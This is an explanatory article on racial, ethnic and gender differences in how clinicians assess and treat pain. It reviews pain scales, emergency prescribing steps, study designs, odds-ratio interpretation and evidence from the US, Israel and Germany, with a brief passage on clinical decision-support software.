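# Racial and gender differences in pain assessment, the implicit bias debate, and clinical decision support

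## How do clinicians judge pain, and where could bias enter?

Doctors and nurses judge pain from what patients tell them and how patients behave, because no instrument measures it directly. They then decide how much relief to give. Many studies, a large share of them American, find that Black and Hispanic patients and women receive less pain treatment than other patients with similar complaints. Researchers disagree about why. There is some evidence for biased perception, false beliefs about the body, automatic attitudes, real differences in pain, and differences between hospitals. The dispute now extends to software that guides care, because developers build it from the same medical records.

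A disparity is a measured difference in care or outcome between groups, whatever its cause. Bias is a difference in judgement or treatment that comes from the patient's group rather than clinical need. Either can exist without the other. For example, bias can be present when two groups get identical treatment but one needs more. Implicit bias is a proposed mechanism, an automatic association or attitude towards a group, which researchers usually infer from response times rather than from what a person says.

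### A symptom with no objective marker

Under the definition used by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), pain is an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that comes with real or possible injury to the body or feels as if it did. In one of the definition's six notes, the IASP distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system activity triggered by a harmful stimulus, and cautions against inferring pain from nerve activity alone. In another, it states that speech is only one way to express pain, so someone who cannot talk may still be in pain.

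A 14-member task force took about two years to agree on the revised IASP definition of pain, which replaced one from 1979. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes an argument over whether doctors, sufferers, drug companies, judges or others have the authority to judge that someone is in pain. The task force sided with the person who has the pain. It wrote in its draft note that a person's report should be "accepted as such and respected", but kept only "respected" in the final note.

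That gap leaves room for a clinician to doubt. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner (2026), in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, point out that respecting a report is different from believing it. A patient may be sure that something is damaged while the clinician finds nothing, and under the definition both positions are valid. They propose letting the observer's view prevail, for the sake of science. But this would let the clinician decide the very cases in which one might suspect the clinician of misjudging some patients more than others.

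No biological test exists to settle such disagreements. Larsson and Eriksson (2026), in *Beyond Pain Scores*, report that no single pain biomarker has entered routine clinical use. Brain-imaging "signatures" of pain work better for pain induced in a laboratory than for the mixed pains of real patients, according to Fabregat-Cid, Escrivá-Matoses and De Andrés (2026), in *From Association to Prediction*. In *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (2025), biological measures were good at identifying the medical conditions that cause pain but poor at predicting the pain people reported. Researchers also check brain scans against patients' own ratings, so a scan can hardly overrule a rating. Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026), in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, conclude that self-report will always be the gold standard.

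Pain assessment is the clinician's estimate of how much pain a patient is in. Researchers call that estimate wrong when it differs from what the patient said. Underassessment means rating the pain lower than the patient does, and undertreatment means giving less relief than the pain calls for. Either can occur without the other. For example, a nurse may fully believe that a patient is in severe pain but be unable to give morphine because no colleague is free to witness it.

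### Putting a number on it

Clinicians usually ask patients to rate their pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). On other scales, patients mark a point on a line, choose a word such as "mild" or "severe", or pick one of six drawn faces.

These ratings are fairly repeatable. *Metric Anatomy of Pain* (2026) gives the 0–10 scale a reliability coefficient above 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between repeated measurements. But two patients who feel the same pain may pick different numbers, and nobody can observe their pain directly to check. The phrase "worst imaginable pain" may also mean little in some cultures, according to *Advancing equitable pain care worldwide requires progress in low- and middle-income settings* (2026).

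When patients cannot rate their own pain, an observer scores it. On the FLACC scale, developed for young children, the observer gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for face, legs, activity, cry and consolability, for a total of 0 to 10. In intensive care, staff can use the Critical Care Pain Observation Tool, which covers facial expression, body movement, muscle tension, and either vocal sounds or how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. The total ranges from 0 to 8, and *The Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for Families (CPOT-Fam)* (2026) gives 2 as the threshold for treatment.

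Observer scales are less objective than they look, because the observer still has to judge whether an expression is a grimace. Trained observers agree well on FLACC, but their scores could still be wrong if they overlook the same signs of pain.

### One broken arm, six steps

An adult might fall off a bicycle and arrive at a British emergency department with what looks like a broken forearm. The patient would need an analgesic, or pain-relieving drug. The strongest analgesics in common use are opioids, such as morphine, which carry a risk of addiction.

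For a suspected fracture of this kind, NICE, the body that writes treatment guidance for the health service in England, recommends paracetamol by mouth for mild pain, paracetamol with codeine (a weaker opioid) for moderate pain, and paracetamol and morphine into a vein for severe pain. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for emergency doctors in the UK, classes pain scores of 1–3 as mild, 4–6 as moderate and 7 or more as severe in *Management of Acute Pain in Adults in the Emergency Department* (2024). A patient who scores 7 rather than 6 can therefore receive morphine rather than codeine.

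Two people with identical X-rays can feel different amounts of pain because of a mix of biological, psychological and social influences, according to IASP's notes. If one group has more pain from the same injury, its members should get more treatment, and the resulting disparity is not bias. But earlier bias can still contribute to a difference in pain. RCEM warns that poorly managed pain can become chronic, so a patient whom clinicians undertreated last year may arrive with more pain this year.

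Patients with little schooling, weak numeracy, cognitive impairment or a different language from the staff can struggle to rate their pain on a number scale, according to *Pain Without Words* (2026). Some people habitually understate their pain, and others may overstate it because they expect not to be believed. These problems can arise without any bias from the clinician, but bias enters if a nurse takes time over the question with one patient and rushes it with the next because of who they are.

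Bias could enter when staff record a patient's pain. Wilson, Dainty and colleagues (2024) write in *Pain in the ED* that UK emergency staff often do not ask about pain or record it. In *Sex bias in pain management decisions*, Guzikevits and colleagues (2024) found that nurses were 10% less likely to record a pain score for female patients. The nurses may have taken women's pain less seriously, but the same gap could arise if the women came in with different complaints or at busier hours.

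The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) reports that emergency staff often trust experience or intuition over the patient's pain score when they choose a drug. The college does not simply condemn this, because it considers scores unreliable in isolation. For example, a doctor learns something useful if a patient reports a 9 while texting with the injured arm. But stereotypes can also affect the doctor's judgment, if the doctor reads the same expression as agony on one face and fuss on another. Doctors also sometimes wonder whether a patient wants the drug rather than pain relief. *Updated EUSEM Guideline* (Hachim-Idrissi, Dobias and colleagues, 2026), from the European emergency medicine society, tells clinicians to assume that the pain is real unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. Doctors are biased if they drop that assumption sooner for some groups than for others.

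Doctors can have good reasons to prescribe different drugs to two patients with the same pain. NICE advises caution with intravenous opioids in frail or older adults. Hachim-Idrissi and colleagues note that some patients who report high scores turn analgesics down, while others want them at scores that doctors would consider low. But a doctor who overestimates the risk of addiction in one group will produce a similar pattern in the records. Fewer opioids do not necessarily mean worse care, either. RCEM cites American evidence that a first opioid prescription from an emergency department may predispose some patients to opioid use disorder, so a group that gets fewer opioids may be in more pain but also at less risk of that disorder.

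Patients may still wait for pain relief after a drug is prescribed. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) lists obstacles including staff shortages, repeated handovers, awkwardly placed drug cupboards and the rule that two people must witness a controlled drug. If one group tends to use departments with more of these problems, its members will wait longer even if every nurse treats every patient alike. A nurse might also answer one patient's call more slowly than another's. The same dose can also relieve pain better in some patients than in others. For example, the body has to convert codeine into its active form, and people's genes affect how well it does so.

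Small differences along this chain multiply. Suppose one group is 5% less likely than another to get through each of the last five steps, having cleared the one before. Its members would be about 23% less likely to receive the drug (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A researcher who counts only the doses given cannot tell which steps produced the gap.

The same problem arises in clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a score, alert, recommendation or display meant to inform a decision about a patient. Some of these tools learn from past records, and what they learn depends heavily on the training label, the recorded quantity that the algorithm learns to predict. An algorithm trained to predict patients' own ratings learns from the second and third steps, while one trained to predict prescriptions learns from whatever happened in the first five, including both good and bad reasons.

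### Whose categories?

The groups in these studies are less clearly defined than they look in a table of results. Race usually means a social grouping by ancestry and appearance, and ethnicity a grouping by shared culture, language or origin. American forms long asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, which is why so many American papers compare "non-Hispanic Black" with "non-Hispanic white" patients. Patients sometimes choose their own category, but sometimes a clerk records a guess based on their appearance. Sex refers to bodily characteristics and gender to identity and social role, but many papers use the words interchangeably for a single box on a form.

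A study's findings cover only the patient categories it used. Guzikevits and colleagues describe patients' sex as "female" or "male", so their results do not show how nurses treat transgender patients. Similarly, results about Black patients in the United States cannot be assumed to hold for "minorities" in general or for Black patients in Belgium. Hachim-Idrissi and colleagues acknowledge that all the studies they cite on ethnicity and pain relief come from the United States, where opioid use took a different course, and that European data are lacking.

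### What each kind of study can show

Record studies use the files that hospitals already keep. Guzikevits and colleagues analyzed 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in two countries and found that female patients were less likely than male patients to be prescribed pain relief. Such studies show how real patients were treated, which no experiment can, but they cannot by themselves explain the difference, because the groups may differ in many ways besides sex.

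Researchers deal with this by adjusting for pain scores, which roughly means using a statistical model to compare women with men who had the same recorded score. In the Guzikevits study, the gap persisted after adjustment for pain scores and numerous other characteristics. This rules out the simplest explanation that doesn't involve bias, that the women reported less pain. The gap could still be due to something the hospital didn't record, such as a patient's refusal of a drug.

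Adjusting for recorded pain scores can also hide bias. If men and women both report a pain score of 8, but the nurse records 6 for the women, the model will compare these women with men who reported 6. If both groups then get codeine, the adjusted gap is zero, even though the women are in more pain than the men they are compared with. Analyses limited to patients with recorded scores have a related problem, since they exclude people whose pain nobody wrote down.

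A vignette study removes most of these doubts by having participants judge a fictional written or filmed case in which the researcher changes only the patient's group. In one such study by Guzikevits and colleagues, 109 nurses judged female patients' pain to be less intense than male patients' pain. With everything else constant, the difference has to come from the patient's sex, which is about as close to a direct demonstration of bias as this field gets. However, participants don't face the pressures of a ward, where patients are waiting and a wrong answer can harm them. They may also guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly. Because no one received or missed a dose, a lower rating is evidence only of underassessment, not undertreatment.

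Within-hospital comparisons account for the possibility that Black and white patients go to different hospitals. Suppose hospital A gives opioids to 60% of its fracture patients and hospital B to 40%, regardless of race. If 80% of white patients go to A and 80% of Black patients go to B, with the rest going to the other hospital, then 56% of white patients and 44% of Black patients get an opioid, a 12-point gap even though no clinician treats patients differently by race. Comparing patients only with others at the same hospital makes this gap disappear. That comparison can show whether staff treat their own patients unequally, but not whether Black and white patients get equal relief overall. A gap that remains within one hospital is harder to explain without bias, but it still isn't proof, because patients there see different doctors, arrive on different shifts and have different injuries.

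## Are Black and Hispanic patients given less pain treatment?

Black patients in American emergency departments get opioids less often than white patients with similar complaints, according to most large studies. Hispanic patients usually get fewer opioids too, though the evidence is less consistent. Researchers still dispute whether either group is less likely to get any painkiller at all.

### Two hospitals and one kind of injury

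Broken bones make a good test because an X-ray confirms the injury. Todd, Samaroo and Hoffman (1993), in *Ethnicity as a Risk Factor for Inadequate Emergency Department Analgesia*, reviewed the records of 139 patients aged 15 to 55 who came to the UCLA emergency department with a broken long bone in 1990 or 1991. They excluded patients who were drunk or confused, or whose injury was more than six hours old. The 31 Hispanic patients were 2.12 times as likely as the 108 non-Hispanic white patients to get no pain medication. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.35 to 3.32.

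The white patients in Los Angeles were more likely to speak English and to have insurance. But when Todd and colleagues adjusted for several such differences at once, ethnicity remained the strongest predictor of who got a painkiller, with an odds ratio of 7.46. The next study's figures show why this does not mean that Hispanic patients were seven times as likely to go without. The estimate is also very rough because the study had so few Hispanic patients, and its confidence interval ran from 2.22 to 25.04.

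Todd, Deaton and colleagues (2000), in *Ethnicity and analgesic practice*, repeated the study at an urban emergency department in Atlanta, with 127 Black and 90 white patients seen over 40 months. They removed ethnic identifiers from the records before a physician coded the injuries and a nurse coded the drugs, so that the patient's race couldn't influence the coding. The records showed similar complaints of pain in both groups, but 57% of the Black patients received an analgesic, compared with 74% of the white patients. Nothing else the team measured explained the gap. Differences between hospitals can't explain it either, because all the patients went to the same one.

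### One gap, several headlines

The Atlanta result can sound modest or alarming, depending on the arithmetic.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What a headline might report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in treatment | 74% − 57% | 17 points | 17 fewer Black patients treated in every 100 |
| Treatment ratio, Black to white | 57 ÷ 74 | 0.77 | Black patients 23% less likely to get a painkiller |
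| Treatment ratio, white to Black | 74 ÷ 57 | 1.30 | White patients 30% more likely to get one |
| Ratio of going untreated | 43 ÷ 26 | 1.65 | Black patients 65% more likely to go without |
| Odds ratio | (57 ÷ 43) ÷ (74 ÷ 26) | 0.47 | Black patients' odds of treatment 53% lower |

All five rows are correct. The published figure for going untreated is 1.66 because the researchers used exact counts rather than rounded percentages. Fewer patients went untreated than were treated, so the same 17-point gap is larger relative to the untreated rate, and a writer who wants a bigger number will use that rate.

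The odds ratio is the most confusing measure because most people don't think about likelihood in terms of odds, which are the number of people treated divided by the number not treated. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when a treatment is rare, but the two differ more when most patients get the treatment. Here the odds ratio is 0.47 and the ordinary ratio is 0.77. Researchers use odds ratios because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them.

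Even specialists misread odds ratios. In *Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain*, Lee, Le Saux and colleagues (2019) combined 14 American studies and found an odds ratio of 0.60 for Black patients getting any analgesic, compared with white patients. They describe this as "40% less likely". But if 74% of white patients got a painkiller, as in Atlanta, an odds ratio of 0.60 would mean that about 63% of Black patients did, making them 15% less likely to get one.

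Headline figures from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. An article in Fortune (2023) by one of the researchers behind a national study reported that white emergency patients were 26% more likely than Black patients to get opioids. The 66% figure from Atlanta is how much more likely Black patients were to go without pain medication. When the Atlanta result is instead expressed as how much more likely white patients were to get medication, it is 30%, close to the national figure.

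### From one hospital to the whole country

In *Trends in opioid prescribing by race/ethnicity for patients seeking care*, Pletcher, Kohn and colleagues (2008) analyzed 156,729 pain-related emergency visits between 1993 and 2005 from the National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey, an annual federal sample of hospital visits. Doctors prescribed an opioid at 31% of visits by white patients, 23% by Black patients, 24% by Hispanic patients and 28% by Asian and other patients. Adjusting for pain severity and other factors made little difference. Compared with white patients, the adjusted odds ratios of receiving an opioid were 0.66 for Black patients, 0.67 for Hispanic patients and 0.79 for the Asian and other group.

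The gap in opioid treatment was widest among patients in severe pain. UCSF's *Blacks, Hispanics less likely to get strong pain drugs in emergency rooms* (2008), a summary from the researchers' university, reports that 52% of white, 42% of Hispanic and 39% of Black patients in this group got an opioid. This suggests that doctors did not favor white patients only when their complaints were minor. The summary also reports that 36% of non-white patients got non-opioid painkillers, compared with 26% of white patients. So at least part of the disparity came from non-white patients getting weaker drugs rather than no treatment.

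A gap in opioids for stomach pain could still reflect milder illness rather than bias, if people without a regular doctor bring milder problems to emergency departments and more of them are Black. *Racial Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Appendicitis in Emergency Departments* (Goyal, Kuppermann and colleagues, 2015) avoids much of this problem by looking only at patients aged 21 or younger whom doctors had diagnosed with appendicitis, in the same national survey from 2003 to 2010.

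Black and white children with appendicitis were about equally likely to get any painkiller (54.8% and 57.0%). But only 20.7% of Black children got an opioid, compared with 43.1% of white children, and Black children were more likely to get only a weaker painkiller, such as ibuprofen. After adjustment for Hispanic ethnicity, an estimated 24.5% of Black children and 58.3% of white children in severe pain got an opioid. Goyal and colleagues suggest that clinicians may recognise pain equally in both groups but respond to it differently. They found no significant gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic children.

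The widely cited appendicitis study is good evidence that a gap existed, but poor evidence of its exact size. Only 8.8% of the visits were by Black patients, and the confidence interval around the 20.7% figure runs from 5.3% to 36.0%. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a study of nearly one million children, but that is the number of visits nationwide that the sample represents. The survey gives each sampled visit a weight, and the weights add up to 0.94 million.

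### Does the kind of pain matter?

Several studies find the largest gaps for conditions where doctors have the least evidence besides the patient's word. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Analgesic Prescription*, Tamayo-Sarver, Hinze and colleagues (2003) used data from the national survey for 1997 to 1999. They found that Black patients were less likely to get opioids for migraine and back pain, but not for broken long bones. They found no link between race and whether patients got an analgesic of any kind. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported that Singhal and colleagues later found a similar pattern in prescriptions at discharge. Black patients got fewer opioids than white patients for back and abdominal pain, but not for toothache, fractures or kidney stones.

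One possible explanation is that an X-ray or scan leaves a doctor less room for doubt, and so for bias. But opioids are also more optional for back pain than for a broken leg, so legitimate factors such as patient preference can affect treatment more. However, Pletcher and colleagues found gaps even for fractures and kidney stones, perhaps because 13 years of data let them detect smaller differences.

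Studies of fracture patients have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues count five studies of long-bone fractures that found no significant association between race or ethnicity and analgesia. In one study, described by NEJM, researchers followed fracture patients at two academic urban emergency departments from 2002 to 2006 and found that 84% of Hispanic, 85% of Black and 86% of white patients got a painkiller. The clinicians knew that researchers were studying their use of analgesics, but not that the study was about ethnicity, so they may have treated everyone more carefully. If so, attention to pain treatment in general might be enough to remove a gap.

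A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can help sort out such conflicts. *Time to take stock* (Meghani, Byun and Gallagher, 2012) covered two decades of American research in many settings. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (Hirani, Benkli and colleagues, 2024) updated it with studies published from 2011 to early 2021. The table gives odds ratios compared with white patients, with 95% confidence intervals. A value below 1 means less treatment, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no gap.

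| Meta-analysis | Treatment | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meghani and colleagues | Opioids, pain not from injury or surgery | 0.66 (0.59–0.75) | 0.70 (0.64–0.77) |
| Lee and colleagues | Any analgesic, acute pain | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) | 0.75 (0.52–1.09) |
| Lee and colleagues | Opioids, acute pain | 0.66 (0.42–1.02) | 0.87 (0.51–1.51) |
| Hirani and colleagues | Any analgesic | 0.87 (0.68–1.11) | 0.88 (0.74–1.04) |
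| Hirani and colleagues | Opioids | 0.83 (0.73–0.94) | 0.80 (0.72–0.88) |

For pain from injury or surgery, Meghani and colleagues found that Black patients got fewer opioids, but they found no significant gap for Hispanic patients. Lee and colleagues also found less analgesia for Black patients with fractures or other injuries (odds ratio 0.59). Their odds ratio for other acute pain was 0.51, but the interval (0.15 to 1.72) was too wide to tell which kind of pain has the larger gap.

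The two newer meta-analyses seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues found a clear gap for Black patients in any analgesic and an uncertain one in opioids, while Hirani and colleagues found a clear gap in opioids and an uncertain one in any analgesic. The choice of studies probably accounts for much of this difference. Lee and colleagues excluded database studies, which left smaller studies, of which more than half were about broken bones and few reported opioids separately. Hirani and colleagues drew on large sets of electronic records from many settings. Even in this analysis, Black patients received less opioid treatment than white patients in only seven of the 15 groups compared. They received more in one group, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

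### Did the gap close as prescribing fell?

Americans' use of prescription opioids fell by about half between 2011 and 2021 as officials tried to curb addiction and overdoses, according to HealthDay's *Opioid Painkillers Less Available To People Of Color*. If doctors had been overprescribing opioids to white patients, this decline might have narrowed the racial gap in opioid use.

Thompson, Stathi and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in racial inequalities*, analysed national data on 203,854 pain-related emergency visits by Black and white patients from 1999 to 2020 and found no meaningful change in the racial gap in opioid prescribing. White patients got opioids at 40% of visits and Black patients at 32%. This is the study behind the 26% headline. In a separate analysis of the same survey, Day and colleagues compared injury visits in the early 2000s and late 2010s and found that non-white patients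 were still getting less pain medication (summarised in Flint, 2025, *Disparity in pain medication prescribing persists*).

The pattern is different in primary care. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* (Thompson, Stathi and colleagues, 2024) examined 94,422 pain-related visits to doctors' offices between 1999 and 2019. Black patients got opioids at 15.6% of visits and white patients at 14.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hispanic patients did get them less often, at 11.2% of visits compared with 14.8% for everyone else. Opioid prescribing at these visits rose from about 10% in 1999 to 21% in 2013–2014 and then dropped quickly, but the ethnic gap did not narrow significantly during the rise or the fall.

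A gap can also shrink by one measure and stay the same by another. If doctors halved their opioid prescribing, from 40% of white patients and 32% of Black patients to 20% and 16%, the difference would fall from eight percentage points to four, but white patients would still be 25% more likely to get an opioid. For every 100 Black patients, four rather than eight would go without an opioid they would have received at the white patients' rate.

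The supply of opioids to communities follows a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution of opioid analgesics by community racial/ethnic and socioeconomic profiles, 2011-2021*, found that communities with a non-white majority received less than those with a white majority in every year and at every level of deprivation. Among the most deprived communities, those with a non-white majority received 78 morphine milligram equivalents, compared with 134 for those with a white majority. This unit converts different opioids into the amount of morphine with the same strength. Because the data describe communities rather than individual patients, they cannot show whether two patients with the same pain got different treatment.

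Evidence from after 2021 is thinner, partly because research lags behind practice. For example, Oliorah and Sansgiry (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities Associated With the Use of Opioids*, use national survey data only up to 2021. Epic Research, part of a company that sells medical-records software, looked at emergency visits from January 2022 to February 2024 and found that Black patients still got opioids less often than Hispanic and white patients. But Jehle, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, studied records from 57 American healthcare organisations and concluded that "We Have Closed the Gap" between Black and white patients. Both findings could be right, since earlier studies most often found no gap in fracture treatment. Black and white patients with fractures could be treated equally even if a gap persists among emergency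 patients as a whole.

Cancer care may also be more equal than emergency care. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Pain Management* (2026) covers 300,048 Americans aged 66 or older who were diagnosed with cancer between 2007 and 2016. In the 90 days after diagnosis, Black patients used pain treatment at an adjusted rate 0.96 times that of white patients. The sample is so large that even this 4% difference is statistically significant.

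### Asian and Indigenous patients, and other countries

Researchers know much less about Asian patients, and even less about Indigenous patients. In the primary care study by Thompson and colleagues, a combined group of Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients got opioids at 9.7% of visits, a rate well below those for Black and white patients. The researchers had to combine them because there were too few Pacific Islander and Native American patients to analyse separately. A low rate in one part of the group could hide a high rate in another, so the result can't show whether Native Americans get less pain treatment. Race was also missing from about a quarter of the records, and the survey's statisticians filled it in with a model.

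Results for Asian patients depend on the setting and the drug. *Racial Disparities in Analgesic and Psychiatric Medication Use During End-Of-Life Care* (2025), a study of Americans with advanced colorectal cancer, found no significant difference between Asian and white patients in whether they used any analgesic, but Asian patients used more non-opioid painkillers. Black patients had lower odds of getting opioids than white patients (odds ratio 0.86), as in most other studies, but Hispanic patients had higher odds (1.12).

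Little of the research comes from outside the United States, as Clarke, Chapman and colleagues (2022) noted in *Does ethnicity affect pain management for people with advanced disease?*, their review of studies from wealthy English-speaking countries. The lack of studies elsewhere doesn't mean that other countries treat patients equally.

### Too little for some, or too much for others?

A gap between two groups does not show which group got the right treatment. In the national emergency department figures, 40% of white patients and 32% of Black patients got an opioid. If 35% of each group needed one, then at least five in every 100 white patients got an opioid unnecessarily, and at least three in every 100 Black patients went without one they needed. If the true need were 45%, doctors would be undertreating both groups, and if it were 25%, they would be overtreating both. The gap is eight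 points in all three cases. Hospital records don't show how many patients needed an opioid, so comparing the two groups can't establish which case is true.

Comparing each group's treatment with a guideline can show whether minority patients are undertreated or white patients are overprescribed. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of patients with recurrent or metastatic cancer, in which 35% of minority patients and 50% of other patients received the drugs that World Health Organization guidelines recommended for them. Both groups were undertreated, minority patients more often. Excess prescribing to white patients could not produce this result by itself, because the guideline sets the same standard for everyone.

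The appendicitis study also suggests that white children were not overtreated, although it did not score care against a guideline. Goyal and colleagues call opioids a cornerstone of treatment for appendicitis pain, yet fewer than half of the white children received one.

Back pain, one of the complaints with the most consistent racial gap, is harder to interpret. Hirani and colleagues explain that in 2022 the CDC, the American public health agency, advised against opioids as the routine or first choice for acute pain and said that other treatments work as well for many common kinds of it. Some of the gap in back pain treatment may therefore come from white patients getting drugs that did them more harm than good. A 2021 abstract by Ly, reproduced in a digest from Legacy Health (2025), suggests that physicians may have treated patients' pain unequally when they knew less about the harms of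 opioids. If so, they may have thought they were giving white patients better care, regardless of the drugs' actual effects. Hoffman and colleagues think that overprescribing to white patients and underprescribing to Black patients both contribute, which seems the most likely explanation across all kinds of pain.

*Disparities in Pain Evaluation and Treatment During Labor* (2025) found that Black women rated their pain slightly higher than white women did and were less likely to receive pain medication, even after adjustment for average pain score. A lower need for treatment is therefore an unlikely explanation, though women can decline medication for their own reasons.

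Few of these studies measured whether the pain went away, which would be the best measure. AHRQ PSNet's *Racial and ethnic differences in emergency department pain management* reports that among children with long-bone fractures, minority children were more likely than others to receive an analgesic and to have their pain fall by at least two points. But they were less likely to get opioids or to achieve the best possible relief. Recording only whether children received a painkiller would have made minority children appear better treated than their peers.

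## Are women given less pain treatment than men?

In emergency care, women usually get somewhat less pain relief than men who report the same amount of pain. Results from surgery and hospital wards are more mixed. The gap in emergency care can shrink or disappear when researchers account for patients' injuries and ages.

### Twenty-five years of argument

The argument that women's pain is undertreated took its present form in Hoffmann and Tarzian's 2001 article "The Girl Who Cried Pain". Bernardes and Samulowitz (2026), in *On the contextuality of gender biases in pain care*, credit them with first noticing the paradox that women report more frequent and more disabling pain than men, yet clinicians seem to underassess and undertreat women's pain more often. If women really are in more pain on average, equal prescribing rates would still leave them undertreated. Hundreds of papers followed,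 and Hoffmann, Fillingim and Veasley (2022) revisited the question in *The Woman Who Cried Pain*.

Much of the early evidence concerned chronic pain. Samulowitz, Gremyr and colleagues (2018), in *"Brave Men" and "Emotional Women"*, reviewed 77 studies published between 2000 and 2015. They found that women got less effective pain relief and fewer opioids than men, but more antidepressants and more referrals to mental health services. They also found that clinicians, like everyone else, expected men to bear pain stoically and women to be emotional about it. Some women in the studies felt that their doctors mistrusted them for looking either too well or not good enough.

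The prescribing results are harder to interpret than the women's accounts. Some antidepressants relieve chronic pain in people who aren't depressed, so a doctor who prescribes one has not necessarily dismissed the pain as psychological. As with back pain, getting fewer opioids may not mean worse care. Acute pain in an emergency department is a clearer test, because the complaint is new and a pain score is usually recorded.

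### The Israeli and American discharge notes

*Sex bias in pain management decisions*, which draws on 21,851 discharge notes, provides some of the best evidence that women are undertreated for pain. In the Israeli data, 38% of women and 47% of men got a prescription for pain relief, according to *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* (2024), a summary from King's College London, one researcher's university. In the American data, the figures were 26% and 31%. Women were therefore about 19% less likely than men to get a prescription in Israel and 16% less likely in the United States.

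The gap appeared at every pain score and in every age group. If it had appeared only among patients with mild pain, the reason might have been that more women had paracetamol at home or didn't want anything. That explanation is less convincing for patients who report a pain score of 9.

Women also got fewer prescriptions for both opioids and non-opioids. In the American national survey, by contrast, non-white patients got fewer opioids but more of the weaker painkillers. A doctor worried about addiction or side effects in women would have a reason to withhold morphine but not ibuprofen. The pattern fits better with doctors thinking women need less relief, although women could also have declined both kinds of drugs more often.

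Male and female doctors both prescribed less to women, so the gap can't come simply from male doctors failing to understand women's pain. Women also spent 30 minutes longer in the department, but pregnancy tests and pelvic examinations, rather than neglect, may explain some of the extra time.

In the experiment by Guzikevits and colleagues, nurses rated a woman's back pain lower than a man's even though both patients had rated their own pain 9 out of 10, according to Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024). This is what we would expect if the nurses held the stereotype that women exaggerate pain. A nurse who instead believed that women tolerate pain better could accept that the woman's pain was a 9 but think she could cope with it. However, the nurses only rated pain, while doctors wrote the prescriptions in the records. The experiment identifies a belief that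 could produce the gap in the records, but it doesn't show how much of the gap that belief produces.

### Sixteen minutes

Studies of abdominal pain have produced some of the most consistent results. Chen and colleagues (2008) studied adults who came to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Men and women had similar pain scores, but 60% of women and 67% of men got an analgesic, and 45% of women and 56% of men got an opioid. Women also waited about 16 minutes longer for their first dose.

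*Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* (2026) found the same delay nearly two decades later, a median of 16 minutes. The men and women differed little in their pain scores, final diagnoses or triage categories, the urgency ratings staff assign on arrival. Men were also more likely to get non-oral drugs, such as injections, and 86% of those doses were opioids. The paper cites a 2023 Australian study that found a delay of 14 minutes.

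Doctors can have practical reasons to take longer to treat a woman's abdominal pain. The pain has more possible causes in women, including ectopic pregnancy, and a doctor may want a test result before choosing a drug. This could explain some of the delay, but it explains less well why women were less likely to get any drug at all.

### How much of the gap survives adjustment?

*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,888 patients whom a German air rescue service treated between 2012 and 2025. On arrival, the helicopter doctors recorded the same average pain score, 4.94, for women and men, but they gave opioids to 50.0% of the women and 57.1% of the men. The service had a protocol throughout this period that tied pain relief to the patient's pain score, so a protocol alone was not enough to produce equal treatment.

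These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.75 for women. After Schmidt and colleagues adjusted for age, the severity of the emergency, whether it involved an injury, and the doctor's sex, the odds ratio was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.929). These factors therefore explain most of the original gap. Injury was particularly important, because 61% of the men had injuries compared with 51% of the women, and doctors gave opioids to injured patients much more often. If 57.1% of men get an opioid, an odds ratio of 0.905 implies that about 54.6% of comparable women do, a gap of two or three percentage points rather than seven.

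It is also unclear whether the German women ended up in more pain. At handover, 1.2% of women and 1.0% of men were still in severe pain, and slightly more women than men had no pain. Perhaps the women needed less medication for the same relief, or the crews used splints and other non-drug measures. The handover scores may also be unreliable, since the person who records them is often the one who gave the treatment.

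Adjustment can also work in the opposite direction. *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* (2024) examined patients on the general wards of a large American hospital. In the raw figures, women got more opioids than men. But the women also reported more pain, and more of them had cancer or were taking opioids before admission. Compared with men who were similar in these ways, women were less likely to get an opioid on the ward and got smaller amounts. The opioids that doctors prescribed for patients to take home did not differ significantly between women and men.

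The last result conflicts with the gap in prescriptions that Guzikevits and colleagues found. One possible reason is that ward doctors have had several days to see how a patient responds to each drug, so they have less need to guess from a single pain score.

### Older women and broken bones

Age can make a gap between men and women look larger than it is. *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain* (Moss, Boorjian and colleagues, 2025) covers 553 patients with a broken thigh bone or upper arm at one American trauma centre. Women waited a median of 76 minutes for pain relief in the emergency department, compared with 57 for men. After adjustment for urgency, pain score, means of arrival and any drugs given in the ambulance, women's wait was 12.9% longer than men's.

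That adjustment did not include age, which explained a good part of the apparent sex gap. About 81% of the women were 65 or older, compared with 64% of the men, and older patients of both sexes waited much longer than younger ones. When Moss and colleagues looked at the two age groups separately, women's waits were 5.0% longer than men's among older patients and only 1.0% longer among younger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

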